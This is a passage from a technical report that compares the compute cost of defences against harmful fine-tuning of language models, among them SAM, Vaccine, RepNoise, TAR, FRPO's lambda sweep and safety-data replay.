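In pretraining, SAM's second gradient roughly doubles the cost of a step, because a step consists of little else. In reinforcement learning, the overhead depends on how much of the time goes into sampling. Let $s$ be that share, and suppose that the remaining time divides as in the table, with 3 units for the gradient and 2 for the reward model and reference policy. If SAM reuses the responses, it adds

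$$0.6\,(1-s)$$

of the original step time. That is 30% if sampling takes half of the time and 12% if it takes 80%. In mathematics, with nearly free scoring, the factor is 0.75 instead of 0.6, and the overhead at 80% sampling is 15%. A critic as large as the policy adds the same percentages, so slow sampling also makes PPO's disadvantage in time smaller than its disadvantage in memory. These shares are illustrations and not measurements.

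The saving disappears if SAM samples new responses from the perturbed policy, which it must do to find very rare failures. The step then takes about twice as long, regardless of $s$.

One can also use SAM for only part of training. Watts and colleagues pretrained a 60-million-parameter model with AdamW and switched to SAM for the last 10% of the steps, while the learning rate was falling. This added about 10% to the compute instead of about 100%, and the model still forgot less after fine-tuning on code than one trained with AdamW throughout. In the OLMo-2-1B experiment, doubling the compute for the last 50 billion tokens added only about 1.2% to the total, because the original pretraining used 4 trillion tokens. Their other two remedies, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final phase, require no extra computation per step.

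Nobody appears to have tried using SAM only late in RLHF training. If it worked, using SAM for the last tenth of training would add 1% to 10% to total compute, depending on how much of that compute goes to sampling. SAM's extra compute is therefore a weak reason to prefer FRPO, and the quality of the resulting policies matters more.

### Measured times for Vaccine

Vaccine, which disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training, needs two forward and backward passes per update. On Llama-2-7B with an A100 GPU, Huang and colleagues measured 0.37 seconds per step for ordinary SFT and 0.73 for Vaccine, while memory rose only from 38.45 to 38.57 GB. They also compared Vaccine with RepNoise, a defence that pushes the model's representations of harmful text towards random noise. For a 13-billion-parameter model on an H100, a step took 0.12 seconds with SFT, 0.24 with Vaccine and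 0.29 with RepNoise. RepNoise needed 76 GB of memory, while the other two needed 49 GB.

Safety training in the Vaccine paper made 50 passes over 2,000 examples in batches of five, or 20,000 steps. At the measured speeds, this takes about 2 hours for SFT and 4 for Vaccine. The experiments used SFT partly because RLHF needs several models in memory and more computation. In GRPO, a Vaccine-style second pass over the same responses would take about as much computation as SAM's second pass.

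A faster version of Vaccine searches for a new disturbance only once every 100 steps, and it took 2% longer than SFT. After later fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers 51.0% of the time, compared with 50.4% for full Vaccine and 59.2% for SFT, so the faster version seems to keep nearly all of the benefit.

However, searching only once every 10,000 steps still gave 53.2%. If that run also had 20,000 steps, two disturbed updates would account for 6.0 of the 8.8 points that full Vaccine gained, which is hard to believe. Either the results vary by several points between runs, or the code keeps applying an old disturbance between searches, which the published algorithm doesn't describe. The faster version saves time, but these figures don't establish how much protection it keeps.

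### The inner loop of TAR

Each TAR update simulates 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning on a copy of the model. Tamirisa and colleagues want safety losses for simulated runs of many different lengths. Separate runs of 1 to 64 steps would take 2,080 steps per update, so they do one run and compute the safety loss at points along it, for example at every fourth step. With 16 such points and one gradient to preserve general ability, an update needs

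$$64 + 16 + 1 = 81$$

gradients, where ordinary SFT needs one. A run of 750 updates, the length for which they plot training losses, comes to about 61,000 gradients. Vaccine's 20,000 steps need 40,000, so the difference between whole runs can be much smaller than the difference between steps. The batches may differ in size, though, so this is not a comparison of training times.

TAR also needs more hardware. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Tamirisa and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each, split the weights and gradients across them, and moved the main optimizer's data to CPU memory during the simulated runs. They describe scaling to larger models as a computational challenge. Shortening the inner loop would save time but weaken the protection, since in their comparison of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, models trained with longer loops resisted harmful fine-tuning for longer.

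The harmless version of TAR suggested earlier as a baseline for FRPO would also need a lot of compute. If each GRPO step simulated 64 steps of fine-tuning on batches of 32 examples, then sampled and scored 128 responses from the fine-tuned copy and computed their gradients, the total would rise from 768 to 7,552 units under the table's assumptions. That is almost ten times as much compute as FRPO uses.

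### The cost of choosing lambda

The rule for $\lambda$ uses the spread of the rewards, which Sabbaghi and colleagues take from the end of training, so a developer has to finish an RLHF run before applying it. One ordinary GRPO run is probably enough, since the spread hardly depended on $\lambda$ in their safety experiments. The rule gives only a starting point for a sweep because of the mismatch in units described earlier.

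Each $\lambda$ may then need its own $\beta$ to keep the final KL divergence comparable, and small values may need a lower learning rate because their gradients are larger. Sabbaghi and colleagues don't report how many runs this tuning took.

Finally, the developer has to fine-tune the candidates to compare them, because their rewards before fine-tuning are nearly identical. The mathematics experiment alone needed eight reinforcement-learning runs and 24 fine-tuning runs on code, three for each model. Such fine-tuning can require substantial compute relative to the reinforcement learning. In the units above, the Mistral safety run uses about 192,000. One pass over the roughly 7,500 problems in GSM8K uses about 22,000, and one over the 52,000 examples in Alpaca uses up to 156,000 (less in practice, because many of them are short).

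Suppose a developer tries five values of $\lambda$, with three values of $\beta$ for each, and tests the best policy for each $\lambda$ on Alpaca. This takes about 3.7 million units of computation. Trying three values of $\beta$ with GRPO takes 0.58 million, so developing a policy with FRPO takes about six times as much computation, even though each step takes the same amount.

A developer who already knows a good $\lambda$ avoids most of this computation. The same $\lambda$ worked best for Mistral and Qwen in safety training, so one sweep may be enough for several models trained on the same reward. A new reward, such as the one for mathematics, probably requires a new sweep.

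The other methods also have settings to tune. Huang and colleagues tried six sizes for Vaccine's disturbance, which takes a day of GPU time at 4 hours per run, before any fine-tuning. The pretraining study by Watts and colleagues included over 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments, but the experiments used relatively little compute. If each used at most 10 million tokens, the limit for the small models, all 3,500 together used less than a fifth of the tokens in one of the longest pretraining runs.

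### Paying once or at every fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues argue that extra computation during safety training is acceptable because it occurs only once, whereas protection during later fine-tuning adds computation for every customer. A typical later job in their experiments, with 20 passes over 1,000 examples, takes about 25 minutes at the speed of ordinary SFT. Their replay baseline adds 500 safety examples to each job, or about 12 minutes. Vaccine adds 2 hours to safety training, so it takes less total time than replay from the tenth job onwards. If tuning Vaccine takes a whole day, it saves time only after well over a hundred jobs.

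Replay can take much less compute than that. In the replay experiment by Sabbaghi and colleagues, the trained model wrote new responses to 5% of the safety prompts, probably about 100 of them, and these responses were added to the GSM8K data. Sampling the responses and training on them for one pass takes about 400 units, less than 2% of the compute for the fine-tuning run. The sweep in the example above takes 3.1 million units more than tuning GRPO, enough for this kind of replay in nearly 8,000 jobs. A KL penalty towards the base policy, like the one that Goel and colleagues adapt to risk, takes more compute than such light replay because it needs a forward pass through a fixed model for every example, which adds about a third to the compute for each job.

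For a company that fine-tunes its own model a few dozen times, light replay takes less compute than searching for $\lambda$, provided that it protects the model well enough. FRPO takes less compute if a suitable $\lambda$ is already known, since it then adds almost nothing to the GRPO run. It can also take less compute overall when a developer releases a popular model that thousands of people fine-tune, though the developer runs the sweep and the savings go to the users.

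Neither approach removes the cost of testing, because anyone who fine-tunes the model still has to check its safety afterwards.
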